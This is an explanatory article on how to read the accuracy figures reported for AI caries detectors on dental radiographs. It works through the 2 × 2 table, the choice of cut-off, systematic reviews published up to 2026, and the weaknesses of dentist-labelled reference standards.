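# How reliable are AI accuracy claims for detecting tooth decay on dental radiographs?

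## What does an AI caries detector do, and what do its accuracy figures mean?

In dental caries, or tooth decay, bacteria turn sugar into acids that dissolve the hard tissue of the tooth. Dentists look for the damage by eye and on X-ray images, called radiographs. An AI caries detector is a program that marks the places on a radiograph that look decayed, to help the dentist, who still makes the diagnosis. Researchers have tested many such programs and often report accuracies between 80 and 99 per cent. But "accuracy" can mean any of about ten different measures, and the same program can score 98 per cent on one and 72 per cent on another.

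### Teeth and radiographs

The crown of a tooth has a hard shell of enamel over softer dentine. Decay usually works from the outside in, so a lesion (one area of decay) may lie in the enamel only or reach the dentine. Some researchers grade the depth more finely. *AI-Dentify* (Pérez de Frutos, Helland and colleagues, 2023), which built detectors from the radiographs of a Norwegian health survey, started with two grades for enamel and three for dentine, then merged these into "enamel caries" and "dentine caries". Depth matters for both detection and treatment. Early lesions are the hardest to see, but as Al-Khalifa, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Caries Detection*, a dentist who catches one can often stop it with fluoride or a sealant.

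The position of decay matters as much as its depth, because a dentist can directly inspect the chewing surface of a molar but not the approximal surfaces, where the tooth touches its neighbours. Decay there can spread under an intact ridge of enamel without being visible from above, which is the main reason for taking a radiograph. Decayed tissue has lost mineral, so it absorbs less of the X-ray beam and appears as a darker patch. The patch may be faint or invisible because a radiograph shows a three-dimensional tooth in two dimensions, so sound enamel and dentine in the path of the beam can partly or completely hide the decay.

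Research on caries detection commonly uses three kinds of radiograph. A bitewing is a small image of the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth, roughly from the canine to the last molar, and is the usual image for approximal caries. A periapical radiograph shows whole teeth down to the tips of the roots, sometimes at an angle less suited to showing caries. A panoramic radiograph shows both jaws at once, but at lower resolution, and neighbouring teeth often overlap where approximal decay begins. Because of these differences, a detector's score on one kind of image is a poor guide to its score on another. *ORCA-EFCD consensus report on clinical recommendation for caries diagnosis. Paper I* (Kühnisch, Aps and colleagues, 2024), written for an expert panel of two European dental societies, favours the bitewing. It advises against taking a panoramic image solely to look for caries, but advises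 dentists to check for decay on any taken for another purpose.

### From a labelled radiograph to a yes or no

Most current detectors are convolutional neural networks, which pass small numerical filters across the image. The first layers respond to edges and changes in brightness, later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer produces the result. Dentists label a collection of radiographs, and a training program then sets the filters by running the network on each image, measuring how far the output is from the label, and slightly adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The networks that Pérez de Frutos and colleagues compared had between 3.9 million and 36.4 million weights.

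In the same project, six dental clinicians drew boxes around the lesions on 13,887 bitewings and graded each lesion. Nearly every image was labelled by more than one of them. Where their boxes overlapped, a program merged them and took the majority's grade, or the more severe grade if the vote was tied. The researchers then discarded unusable images and those with a lesion of unclear grade, and divided the remaining 8,342 into five parts. They trained the network on three parts, used a fourth during training to check for overfitting (matching quirks of the training images that do not recur elsewhere), and kept the fifth for testing. They repeated this process five times, rotating the parts, which is called cross-validation.

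An AI caries detector's output depends on its design. Some networks assign a class, such as "decayed" or "sound", to a whole image, a tooth or a small cut-out, as in *Classification of Approximal Caries in Bitewing Radiographs Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Moran, Faria and colleagues, 2021). Others draw a box around each suspected lesion, as the networks in *AI-Dentify* do. Kunt, Kybic and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs*, also took this approach, preparing 3,989 bitewings with boxes around 7,257 lesions. Other networks outline each lesion pixel by pixel. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Dental Caries Segmentation in Panoramic Radiographs Using Dual-Stage Deep Learning*, use one network to find each tooth on a panoramic image and another to trace the decay inside it.

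The detector bases every class, box or outlined pixel on a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more an area looks like what the dentists labelled as decay. The developer picks a cut-off, and the detector reports decay only when the score is above it.

### Counting hits and misses

Once every answer is a yes or a no, researchers can compare it with a diagnosis that they treat as the truth, the reference standard. Four outcomes are possible, and their counts make up the 2 × 2 table. Bayraktar and Ayan (2022), in *Diagnosis of interproximal caries lesions with deep convolutional neural network*, supply a good example. They drew 1,000 bitewings at random from a database, trained a box-drawing network on 800 of them, with labels from two experienced dentists, and tested it on the other 200. They counted by approximal surface. Ammar and Kühnisch (2024), in *Diagnostic performance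 of artificial intelligence-aided caries detection on bitewing radiographs*, print the four counts for the test:

| | Decayed by the reference standard | Sound by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the surface | 271 true positives (TP) | 42 false positives (FP) | 313 |
| Program does not flag it | 104 false negatives (FN) | 2,283 true negatives (TN) | 2,387 |
| Total | 375 | 2,325 | 2,700 |

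All the usual measures come from these four numbers, except the area under the curve, which needs the scores themselves.

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 271 / 375 = 72.3% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 2,283 / 2,325 = 98.2% |
| Positive predictive value (also called precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 271 / 313 = 86.6% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 2,283 / 2,387 = 95.6% |
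| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 2,554 / 2,700 = 94.6% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 542 / 688 = 0.79 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 40 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.28 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | (TP × TN) / (FP × FN) | 142 |

Sensitivity is the share of decayed surfaces that the program flags, and specificity is the share of sound surfaces that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged surfaces that are decayed. A dentist looking at a flag needs the predictive value, which depends on how common decay is among the patients. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008) cites psychological research in which doctors often confused sensitivity and specificity with predictive values and overestimated what a positive result means.

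### Why "95 per cent accurate" can hide a quarter of the lesions

The program in the example is right about 94.6 per cent of surfaces. It also misses 104 of the 375 decayed ones, or 28 per cent. Both statements are correct, and the arithmetic that reconciles them is short. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common decay is in the test set:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

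Only 13.9 per cent of the test surfaces were decayed, so specificity (0.982) counts about six times as much as sensitivity (0.723) in the overall accuracy, which is 0.139 × 0.723 + 0.861 × 0.982 = 0.946. If the program had missed half of all the lesions and raised no more false alarms, its accuracy would still have been about 91 per cent.

On Bayraktar and Ayan's test set, a program that called every surface sound would be right about all 2,325 sound surfaces, giving it an accuracy of 86 per cent and a sensitivity of zero. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends reporting a similar baseline, the score from guessing at random in proportion to the prevalence, beside any measure that class imbalance can distort. That baseline would be 76 per cent here. Ammar and Kühnisch found that 86 per cent of the studies in their review reported an accuracy of at least 80 per cent,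 a level that calling every surface sound would exceed on this test set.

The program still made far fewer errors than the do-nothing program would have made (146 against 375), and it raised only 42 false alarms in 2,325 sound surfaces. Its sensitivity of 72 per cent is not low for this task. Kühnisch and colleagues put the usual sensitivity of small radiographs taken inside the mouth at about 40 to 60 per cent, with a specificity of 80 to 90 per cent, but those figures come from other teeth and other reference standards, so they are not directly comparable. The problem is the headline accuracy figure, which would be nearly the same for a much worse detector.

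Accuracy also depends on the share of diseased cases in the test set, which makes it hard to compare between studies. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing measures for image analysis, gives the example of an algorithm with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Its accuracy is 85 per cent when half the cases are diseased and 89 per cent when nine in ten are. One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. For Bayraktar and Ayan's program it is 85 per cent, ten percentage points below the ordinary accuracy.

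### What the cut-off does

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the program's cut-off for flagging decay. A lower cut-off flags more surfaces, which catches more decay but raises more false alarms. Garcia Cañas, Bonfanti Gris and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Diagnosis of interproximal caries lesions in bitewing radiographs*. They ran 300 bitewings through a web-based caries program that attaches a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent to its findings, and scored the same output at four cut-offs. The diagnostic odds ratios in the last column are calculated from their sensitivities and specificities.

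| Confidence that counts as decay | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 42.0% | 70.8% | 13 |
| 25% or more | 69.8% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 82.0% | 14 |
| 50% or more | 57.0% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 85.6% | 20 |
| 75% or more | 41.6% | 98.5% | 88.6% | 86.1% | 47 |

Accuracy is highest in the bottom row, where the program misses 58 per cent of the lesions, so a developer who tuned it for accuracy alone would choose that setting. The figures imply that about 22 per cent of the cases were decayed, so calling every case sound would have been about 78 per cent accurate. The setting that finds the most decay is less accurate than that, at 70.8 per cent.

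Garcia Cañas and colleagues preferred the 25 per cent cut-off for telling healthy teeth from decayed ones, but another user could reasonably choose a different one. A false positive may lead to a filling in a sound tooth, and a false negative may leave a lesion to grow until the next check-up. How a clinic weighs these harms depends on its patients and on what its dentists do when the program flags possible decay. A reader cannot validly combine the sensitivity from one row with the specificity from another, or compare two programs on sensitivity alone when their developers chose different cut-offs.

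To avoid choosing a single cut-off, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) for every possible cut-off. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked decayed surface gets a higher score than a randomly picked sound one. It is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if they separate decayed from sound surfaces perfectly. Bayraktar and Ayan report an AUC of 0.87.

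A program tested on one set of images should have one AUC, since the curve already covers all the cut-offs. Garcia Cañas and colleagues report four, one for each row of the table, ranging from 0.70 to 0.78. Each is almost exactly the average of the sensitivity and specificity in its row, which is the area under a "curve" drawn through a single point. These AUCs are in effect balanced accuracies, so they depend on the cut-off.

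### Likelihood ratios and the diagnostic odds ratio

Likelihood ratios measure how much a result should change a dentist's estimate of the odds of decay. In the Bayraktar example, the positive likelihood ratio of 40 means that the detector was 40 times as likely to flag a decayed surface as a sound one. The odds of decay after a flag are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. Before the test the odds were 375 to 2,325, or 0.16. After a flag they are 0.16 × 40, or about 6.5 to 1. This is a probability of 87 per cent, which matches the positive predictive value in the table. For a surface without a flag, the odds are multiplied by the negative likelihood ratio of 0.28, which reduces them to a little more than a quarter of what they were.

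The diagnostic odds ratio is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. Reviewers like it because it summarizes a test's performance in one number, with 1 meaning a useless test. Whiting and colleagues warn that this summary loses information, because a test with high sensitivity and low specificity can have the same odds ratio as a test with the opposite profile. The caries studies support this warning. Among the five studies of overall caries detection for which Ammar and Kühnisch report counts, Bayraktar and Ayan's program has the highest diagnostic odds ratio, 142, but also the lowest sensitivity. Its odds ratio is high because it produces very few false alarms. In the table of cut-offs, the odds ratio more than triples as the share of lesions found drops by half.

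### Scoring boxes and outlines

When a program only draws boxes around decay, its false positives are easy to count, but its true negatives are not, because there is no set number of places where it correctly drew no box. Unless researchers divide the image into surfaces or teeth, as Bayraktar and Ayan did, they cannot complete the 2 × 2 table or calculate specificity, accuracy or the diagnostic odds ratio. Ammar and Kühnisch had to leave two studies out of their calculations for this reason.

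Researchers in this position use precision, recall and F1, none of which uses true negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Researchers also need a rule for when a box counts as a hit. Usually they divide the area shared by the program's box and the dentists' box by the total area the two cover. The box is a hit if this fraction, called the intersection over union (IoU), reaches a chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold turns some hits into misses. Pérez de Frutos and colleagues chose a fairly lenient threshold of 0.3 because they preferred to catch possible lesions.

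The study's best network reached a mean F1 of 0.55 on 197 bitewings that all six clinicians had labelled together. This score is not directly comparable with an accuracy of 95 per cent, because a box counted as correct only if it was in the right place and had the right lesion type, and the thousands of easy sound surfaces that raise an accuracy figure were left out. The best of the six clinicians, working alone on the same images, scored 0.50.

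Kim and colleagues report a Dice coefficient of 0.95 for their network's outlines of decay. Dice measures how well the traced area matches the dentists' tracing, using the same formula as F1 but counting pixels instead of lesions. Because one large cavity can contain more pixels than several early spots in the enamel, a score of 0.95 does not mean that the network finds 95 per cent of lesions.

### What counts as a case, and where the cases come from

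The unit of analysis is whatever a study counts as one case, such as a patient, an image, a tooth, a surface, a lesion or a patch of an image. Bayraktar and Ayan counted surfaces, so their 200 test radiographs yielded 2,700 cases. For another study in Ammar and Kühnisch's table, by Suttapak and colleagues, the four counts add up to 450, the number of test radiographs, which suggests that each image was one case. The choice of unit affects the accuracy figures. Bayraktar and Ayan's 42 false alarms amount to under 2 per cent of sound surfaces, but if each fell on a different radiograph, about one image in five would have a false alarm. Counting by image can also raise sensitivity, because an image with three lesions counts as correctly identified even if the program detects only one of them.

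Every figure so far also depends on the reference standard, which in most caries studies is the opinion of one or more dentists who looked at the same radiographs. Their errors become part of the score. Garcia Cañas and colleagues went further and confirmed the dentine lesions by opening the tooth. Machine-learning papers often call the labels "ground truth". *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* records that CLAIM, a checklist for reports on AI in medical imaging, replaced that term with "reference standard" in 2024. Under CLAIM, researchers should also state who did the labelling and how far the labellers agreed.

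The last distinction concerns where the test images come from. In internal validation, researchers test a program on images that they held back from the same source as the training data. In external validation, they test the unchanged program on data from other clinics, patients or machines. Bayraktar and Ayan's test was internal, because all 1,000 radiographs came from one database. The word "validation" can mislead, because programmers also use it for checks they run during training, which do not test the finished program. Tejani and Klontzas (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, therefore discourage the word and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing". Most caries papers still use the older terms.

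### Combining studies

One test on 200 radiographs is limited evidence, so researchers collect many tests in a systematic review. Cochrane's *What are diagnostic test accuracy reviews* describes how reviewers search for all relevant studies using a method they have published beforehand, appraise how reliable each study is, and combine the results. Combining the results is called meta-analysis. It produces a pooled estimate, a weighted average in which more precise studies generally count for more, with an interval to show the uncertainty. For diagnostic tests, statisticians usually pool sensitivity and specificity jointly, because choosing a cut-off that raises one tends to lower the other. They also use a random-effects model, which allows for real differences in accuracy between studies instead of treating all the variation as chance.

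A meta-analysis that pools sensitivity and specificity needs each study's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, or enough other figures to reconstruct them. Many papers on caries detectors report only percentages. Ammar and Kühnisch found 14 eligible studies among 935 records. Only four reported a complete 2 × 2 table of these counts, and a fifth gave enough detail to work one out, so the pooled sensitivity and specificity for caries of any depth come from five studies.

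## What accuracy do the systematic reviews report?

Since 2022, at least seven groups have reviewed tests of AI caries detectors. Four averaged the results and found specificities close to 90 per cent, but their sensitivities ranged from 76 to 94 per cent. The other three judged the studies too different, or reported in too little detail, to average. The two latest reviews reach different conclusions about whether the evidence justifies clinical use.

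### Reviews that give a range

Mohammad-Rahimi, Motamedian and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning for caries detection*, searched the literature up to April 2021 and found 42 studies with accuracies from 68 to 99 per cent. Only 23 used bitewing, periapical or panoramic radiographs. Most of the others used photographs of the teeth, and a few used techniques such as near-infrared transillumination, which shines light through the tooth and produced the 68 per cent figure. Networks that classify radiographs were 82 to 99.2 per cent accurate on periapical images, 87.6 to 95.4 per cent on bitewings and 86.1 to 96.1 per cent on panoramic images. All of these are best results, because the reviewers took only the most accurate network from any study that compared several.

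Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because few papers reported the necessary counts and the methods varied too much. They calculated diagnostic odds ratios for the classification studies that reported both sensitivity and specificity, and these ranged from 2.27 to 32,767. A program with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 60 per cent on both to reach the lower ratio and about 99.5 per cent to reach the higher. The reviewers called the reported accuracy promising but the quality of the studies low, and suggested that dentists could use such programs to assist them.

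Other reviews from that period reported similar ranges. *Examining the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting dental caries* (Arzani, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracies of 68.6 to 99.0 per cent for a 2020 review by Prados-Privado and colleagues, and 73.3 to 98.8 per cent for a 2022 review by Khanagar and colleagues.

*Artificial intelligence for radiographic imaging detection of caries lesions* (Albano, Galiano and colleagues, 2024) covers only radiographs. It includes 20 studies up to January 2023: nine of bitewings, six of panoramic images and five of periapical images. Accuracy ranged from 73 to 98 per cent in the ten studies that reported it, with a median of 91 per cent. Sensitivity was lower, ranging from 44 to 86 per cent in eleven studies, with a median of 75 per cent. The two medians come from partly different studies, but one would expect accuracy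 to exceed sensitivity when most teeth or surfaces in a test are sound.

The lowest and highest sensitivities both come from panoramic radiographs. Zadrożny and colleagues tested a program called Diagnocat on 30 images and found a sensitivity of 44 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. Vinayahalingam and colleagues reached a sensitivity of 86 per cent with a network that analysed only wisdom teeth. Albano and colleagues did not pool the results of the studies they reviewed, because the networks, datasets and measures differed and too many figures were missing. They still concluded that AI had shown good diagnostic performance and could become an important aid.

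### Reviews that give an average

Ammar and Kühnisch, who searched in April and November 2023, made the task easier by accepting only bitewings. Their five pooled studies gave a sensitivity of 87 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 76 to 94) and a specificity of 89 per cent (75 to 96). The counts they print show that results varied widely between studies. Sensitivity was 72 per cent for Bayraktar and Ayan's program and for another by Chen and colleagues, but 96 per cent for Suttapak and colleagues' network. Specificity ranged from 63 per cent in a study by Panyarak and colleagues to 98 per cent for Bayraktar and Ayan's program. Ammar and Kühnisch saw value in AI as a diagnostic aid, but warned that good, fully reported and externally validated studies were scarce.

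The highest pooled sensitivity comes from Carvalho, Nolden and colleagues at Semmelweis University, who in 2024 reviewed 21 studies of approximal caries on bitewings. *AI-assisted bitewing radiographs have high accuracy for caries detection, reveals research* (Dali, 2025) reports that they found a sensitivity of 94 per cent (78 to 99) and a specificity of 91 per cent (84 to 95). The positive predictive value varied far more, from 87 per cent down to 15 per cent, at which only about one flag in seven marked real decay. Carvalho and colleagues judged the accuracy clinically acceptable and advised dentists to verify every positive finding before treating it. According to Dental Tribune's *New analysis investigates the accuracy of AI in approximal caries detection*, they could not compare the programs with experts because the studies had not published the data.

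Abbott, Saikia and Anthonappa (2025) reviewed a wider range of studies in *Artificial Intelligence Platforms in Dental Caries Detection* and found a much lower sensitivity. Their 45 studies, 33 of radiographs and 12 of clinical images, reported accuracies from 41.5 to 98.6 per cent. Their meta-analysis of seven studies gave a sensitivity of 76 per cent (65 to 85) and a specificity of 91 per cent (86 to 95). They called AI promising but not yet consistent enough across kinds of image.

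Arzani and colleagues conducted an umbrella review, which is a systematic review of systematic reviews. They identified 137 primary studies from 14 reviews and combined data from 20 of those studies in a meta-analysis. The pooled sensitivity was 85 per cent and the pooled specificity was 90 per cent.

The most recent review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* (Chaple Gil, Suazo Galdames and colleagues, 2026), again reports ranges. Its search ran to June 2026 and found 28 eligible studies, twelve of which gave exact counts for a program working alone. Across these twelve, sensitivity ranged from 36 to 94 per cent and specificity from 70 to 98 per cent. These ranges are not for radiographs alone, because only seven of the twelve studies used ordinary radiographs. The others used photographs, fluorescence images, surface scans of the teeth or cone-beam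 CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan.

| Review | Search up to | Images | Studies | Headline figures | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues | April 2021 | Radiographs, photographs, light-based images | 42, none pooled | Accuracy 68–99% | Promising as an assistant; study quality low |
| Albano and colleagues | January 2023 | Bitewing, periapical, panoramic | 20, none pooled | Sensitivity 44–86%, accuracy 73–98% | Good performance; potentially an important aid |
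| Ammar and Kühnisch | November 2023 | Bitewing | 14, five pooled | Sensitivity 87%, specificity 89% | Promising; too few sound, externally validated studies |
| Carvalho and colleagues, from Dali | August 2024 | Bitewing | 21 | Sensitivity 94%, specificity 91% | Clinically acceptable; experts should verify positive findings |
| Abbott and colleagues | March 2024 | Radiographs, clinical images | 45, seven pooled | Sensitivity 76%, specificity 91% | Promising; needs refinement |
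| Arzani and colleagues | October 2024 | Radiographs, photographs, cone-beam CT | 14 reviews; 20 of 137 primary studies pooled | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 90% | Clinical use justified |
| Chaple Gil and colleagues | June 2026 | Radiographs, photographs, cone-beam CT, others | 28, none pooled | Sensitivity 36–94%, specificity 70–98% (12 studies) | No transferable benchmark; certainty very low |

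### What the reviewers agree on

The pooled specificities are within two percentage points of one another. The pooled sensitivities differ by up to 18 points, but their confidence intervals are so wide that even those of the highest and lowest overlap. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers were partly averaging the same tests. Arzani and colleagues pooled four of the five studies that Ammar and Kühnisch pooled, and at least four of the seven reviews include Bayraktar and Ayan's 200 test radiographs.

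Decay confined to the enamel seems harder for the programs to find. Ammar and Kühnisch pooled three studies that separated lesions by depth, and got a sensitivity of 84 per cent for dentine caries and 71 per cent for enamel caries. The data from one of the three, by Chen and colleagues, are doubtful because the enamel counts are the dentine counts in reverse order. The combined counts from the other two still show a gap, with 83 per cent for dentine and 73 per cent for enamel. Nearly all of that gap comes from the study by Panyarak and colleagues, whose network found 88 per cent of dentine lesions and 66 per cent of enamel lesions. Suttapak and colleagues' network did almost equally well on both.

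Other reviewers reported little more about lesion depth. Albano and colleagues describe a network for periapical radiographs that found severe lesions more easily than mild ones. Arzani and colleagues tried to analyse lesions of different depths separately, but most of the programs they reviewed reported only "caries", without giving its depth. It is plausible that programs detect severe lesions more easily, since dentists do too, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

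All seven groups also report missing or incompatible data, and even those that favour AI say dentists should remain in charge. Arzani and colleagues, who recommend AI most strongly, write that it should not replace human judgement.

### Which years of AI the figures describe

The 14 studies that Ammar and Kühnisch reviewed appeared between 2020 and 2023. Arzani and colleagues date 18 of their 20 pooled studies to 2021 or 2022. The networks in these studies include ResNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, which date from 2015 to 2018. Albano and colleagues include a small neural network from 2008. The figures therefore show how detectors from a few years ago scored in published tests, and a dentist buying a program in late 2026 may get something better.

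The evidence on newer systems is harder to summarize. Chaple Gil and colleagues reviewed studies from 2021 to 2026, about half of them from 2026, but declined to pool the results, so their review gives no average accuracy for recent programs. *From remote screening to precision prevention* (2026) describes another review, of 23 bitewing studies published before March 2025, with accuracies from 70 to 99 per cent. This is close to the range reported in 2022, but because it includes the older studies, it could not have narrowed even if newer systems were better, so it does not show that progress has stalled.

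At least one newer result is well above the pooled figures. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Novel AI-Based Software in the Detection of Dental Caries* reports a sensitivity of 89.2 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent on bitewings, counted by tooth surface. It appeared in August 2026, after the last of these searches, and covers a single program tested on existing radiographs labelled by experts.

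### Is clinical use justified?

In August 2025 Arzani and colleagues concluded that AI diagnosis of caries is accurate and that "its use in clinical practice is justified". Thirteen months later Chaple Gil and colleagues concluded that the evidence "does not support a transferable accuracy benchmark", meaning a figure a clinic could expect to hold for its own patients. They rated the certainty of the evidence very low, the lowest of the four grades in GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence.

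Arzani and colleagues argue from their averages, in which a positive result was about ten times as likely for a decayed case as for a sound one. In their pooled data, where 27.3 per cent of cases were decayed, this means that 79 per cent of positive results were correct and 6 per cent of negative results missed decay. Their diagnostic odds ratio of 71 was well above the figures they quote from earlier meta-analyses for visual examination (20) and fluorescence devices (14). When they left out one study at a time, average sensitivity and specificity moved by only about one percentage point.

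The 79 per cent holds only at that prevalence. With the same likelihood ratio, it would fall to about 63 per cent on Bayraktar and Ayan's test set, where 13.9 per cent of surfaces were decayed, and to about 36 per cent if 5 per cent were decayed. The stability of the averages suggests that no single study distorts them, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that most of the studies share, because removing one study still leaves the others in the average.

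Chaple Gil and colleagues object to averaging results across the studies. Finding early enamel decay between teeth on a bitewing is a different task from deciding whether a tooth on a panoramic image is decayed, or from spotting an open cavity in a photograph. An average across such tasks depends on how many studies of each kind are included. Of the 20 studies in Arzani and colleagues' review, six used periapical radiographs, five bitewings, five panoramic radiographs, three photographs and one cone-beam CT.

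Arzani and colleagues warn that mixing image types may make the result harder to interpret, and they ran separate analyses by type. They also found that over 95 per cent of the variation between studies was more than chance would explain. They defend the comparison by stating that the studies used the same detection method, reference standard and algorithm, but their own table lists a single dentist as the reference standard in some studies and several experts in others. Some of the studies also concern only enamel or only dentine.

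Chaple Gil and colleagues also object to the narrow confidence intervals in this literature, because many studies count several teeth or surfaces from one patient as if they came from different people. Surfaces in the same mouth share an X-ray machine, an image quality and a history of decay, so 2,000 surfaces from 100 patients carry less information than 2,000 surfaces from 2,000 patients. Treating surfaces from the same patient as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. The reviewers also lowered their rating of the evidence because every study had a high risk of bias, the results were inconsistent and some studies may be missing.

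Chaple Gil and colleagues distinguish accuracy from benefit to patients, which Arzani and colleagues do not. A program can find more decay without benefiting patients if dentists respond to its flags with unnecessary fillings. Chaple Gil and colleagues found only two controlled experiments on dentists using AI. Sensitivity rose in both, but specificity fell in one and dentists chose more invasive treatment in the other.

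Their review also has a serious weakness. Automatic rules discarded 130,245 of the 137,274 records from the database searches before anyone read them, and the team kept no sample to check how many relevant studies were discarded. The 28 studies may therefore be an incomplete set. Adding the missing studies could change the ranges but would be unlikely to remove the differences between tasks, which also appear in Arzani and colleagues' pool.

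A sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent are hardly in dispute, since both fall well inside the ranges that Chaple Gil and colleagues report. They also have the better argument about what those figures can support, because a dentist cannot use an average over five kinds of image to predict how one program will perform on bitewings. "Very low certainty" means that the true accuracy could be substantially different from the reported figures. It does not mean that the programs are inaccurate, and some may well be as good as their published scores.

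Not all reviewers have become more cautious since 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection*, a scoping review (a broad survey of a field) from March 2026, reports that AI often matched or surpassed clinicians, particularly on early and approximal decay. Such comparisons assume that the diagnosis used to score both the AI and the clinicians is correct.

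## How good is the diagnosis against which the AI is scored?

Most figures in these reviews measure how often a program agrees with dentists who looked at the same radiograph. If a lesion leaves no trace on the image, the dentists and the program both miss it, and the study counts the surface as correctly called sound. Stronger reference standards exist, but the best require an extracted tooth.

### The possible reference standards

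The most direct check is histology, which means cutting open an extracted tooth and examining the tissue. *Optical Coherence Tomography for Assessing the Severity of Dental Caries* calls this the accepted reference standard for lesion depth in laboratory studies. For that study, researchers sawed 110 teeth lengthwise through the middle of the lesion and polished the cut surfaces to see where the decay ended. In *Developing the Benchmark*, Boldt, Schuster and colleagues (2024) searched more carefully for the deepest point. They dried each decayed tooth in alcohol, embedded it in resin, sawed it just short of the lesion and ground it down in small steps, photographing the surface at each step, until they reached the lesion's greatest extent. An expert graded the photographs twice, three months apart, and changed the grade in only two cases.

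Micro-CT, a miniature version of the hospital CT scan, maps mineral loss in three dimensions without cutting the tooth, but its radiation dose confines it to the laboratory. Boca, Truyen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of micro-CT imaging and histology for approximal caries detection*, matched histological slices of 60 teeth with the corresponding micro-CT slices and had four dentists grade both. The two grades were identical for 64 per cent of the surfaces. The dentists called 36 per cent of surfaces sound on histology and 47 per cent on micro-CT. Researchers do not fully agree on where a lesion ends in a histological section, so even the strongest standards involve some judgement.

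Both methods also depend on which teeth dentists extract. Kühnisch, Janjic Rankovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Identifying and Avoiding Risk of Bias in Caries Diagnostic Studies* that these are usually premolars and wisdom teeth from adolescents having orthodontic treatment. A test may perform differently on these teeth than on the molars of older adults. Some researchers examine the tooth in the mouth first and check it after extraction, as in *Clinical Performance of Diagnostic Methods in Third Molar Teeth*, where two examiners graded the extracted wisdom teeth by micro-CT. That study concerned decay on the chewing surface, and its design suits only teeth that need extraction anyway.

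If the patient keeps the tooth, a dentist can confirm decay by drilling into it. This is ethical only where the tooth needs a filling, so the dentist can verify a suspected deep lesion but not a surface that looks sound. Lesions that nobody suspected go uncounted, which makes sensitivity look higher than it is. This is called verification bias. One compromise is a different standard for each lesion depth. *In Vivo Comparison of Laser Fluorescence, Near-Infrared Transillumination, and Conventional Methods* used an examiner's opening of the tooth to confirm dentine caries, but for enamel caries it used three examiners' consensus from a visual examination and a bitewing.

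Clinical examination alone is a poor standard for hidden approximal surfaces. Kunt and colleagues mention three AI studies that checked the labelled lesions clinically, and suspect that the checks did more harm than good.

The remaining option is the opinion of dentists who read the radiograph. Kühnisch and colleagues class a radiograph used this way as a "pseudo-reference standard", less powerful than a rigorous one. They also advise researchers to keep information from the test under evaluation out of the reference standard as far as possible. A study goes against this advice when it gives the same radiograph to the program and to the dentists who judge it.

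AI researchers have a practical reason for accepting dentists' labels as the reference diagnosis. They need thousands of images to train a network, and usually take them from the archives of a clinic or a health survey. The teeth in those images are still in the patients' mouths, so researchers can't section them to check for decay, but a dentist can label the radiographs without seeing the patients.

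### Who does the labelling

In the 14 bitewing studies that Ammar and Kühnisch reviewed, an average of two dentists per study labelled the images, and two studies relied on a single dentist. The labellers had between 3 and 25 years of clinical experience. Ammar and Kühnisch call one dentist's opinion a "fuzzy" standard, because experts differ considerably and a program trained on one person's labels will reflect that person's skill.

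Pérez de Frutos and colleagues had six labellers for their 13,887 bitewings from the Norwegian HUNT4 Oral Health Study, but about a third of the images (4,565) had a lesion that a clinician could not clearly grade.

The six annotators each labelled the 197 test images alone, and much later agreed on joint labels. Individually, they missed between 16 and 63 per cent of the lesions in the consensus they had helped to write. Some of these misses are probably disagreements about a lesion's type, because the researchers averaged the rates over three types, and a dentine lesion labelled as enamel counts as a missed dentine lesion.

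The best network missed 15 per cent. However, it had learned from the merged labels of the same six people, so the test measured how well it predicted that group's opinion. It did this better than any one member, which is a real achievement, but the result gives no information about lesions that all six overlooked.

Kunt and colleagues looked at disagreement more closely in a 2024 follow-up study. Four dentists with more than fifteen years of experience and three with less than five marked every lesion they could find on the same 100 bitewings. So did the dentist who had labelled the training images for the team's program. The experts each marked between 241 and 425 lesions. The two experts who differed most disagreed on 228 lesions, which implies that they agreed on about 219. Even the closest pair disagreed on 76.

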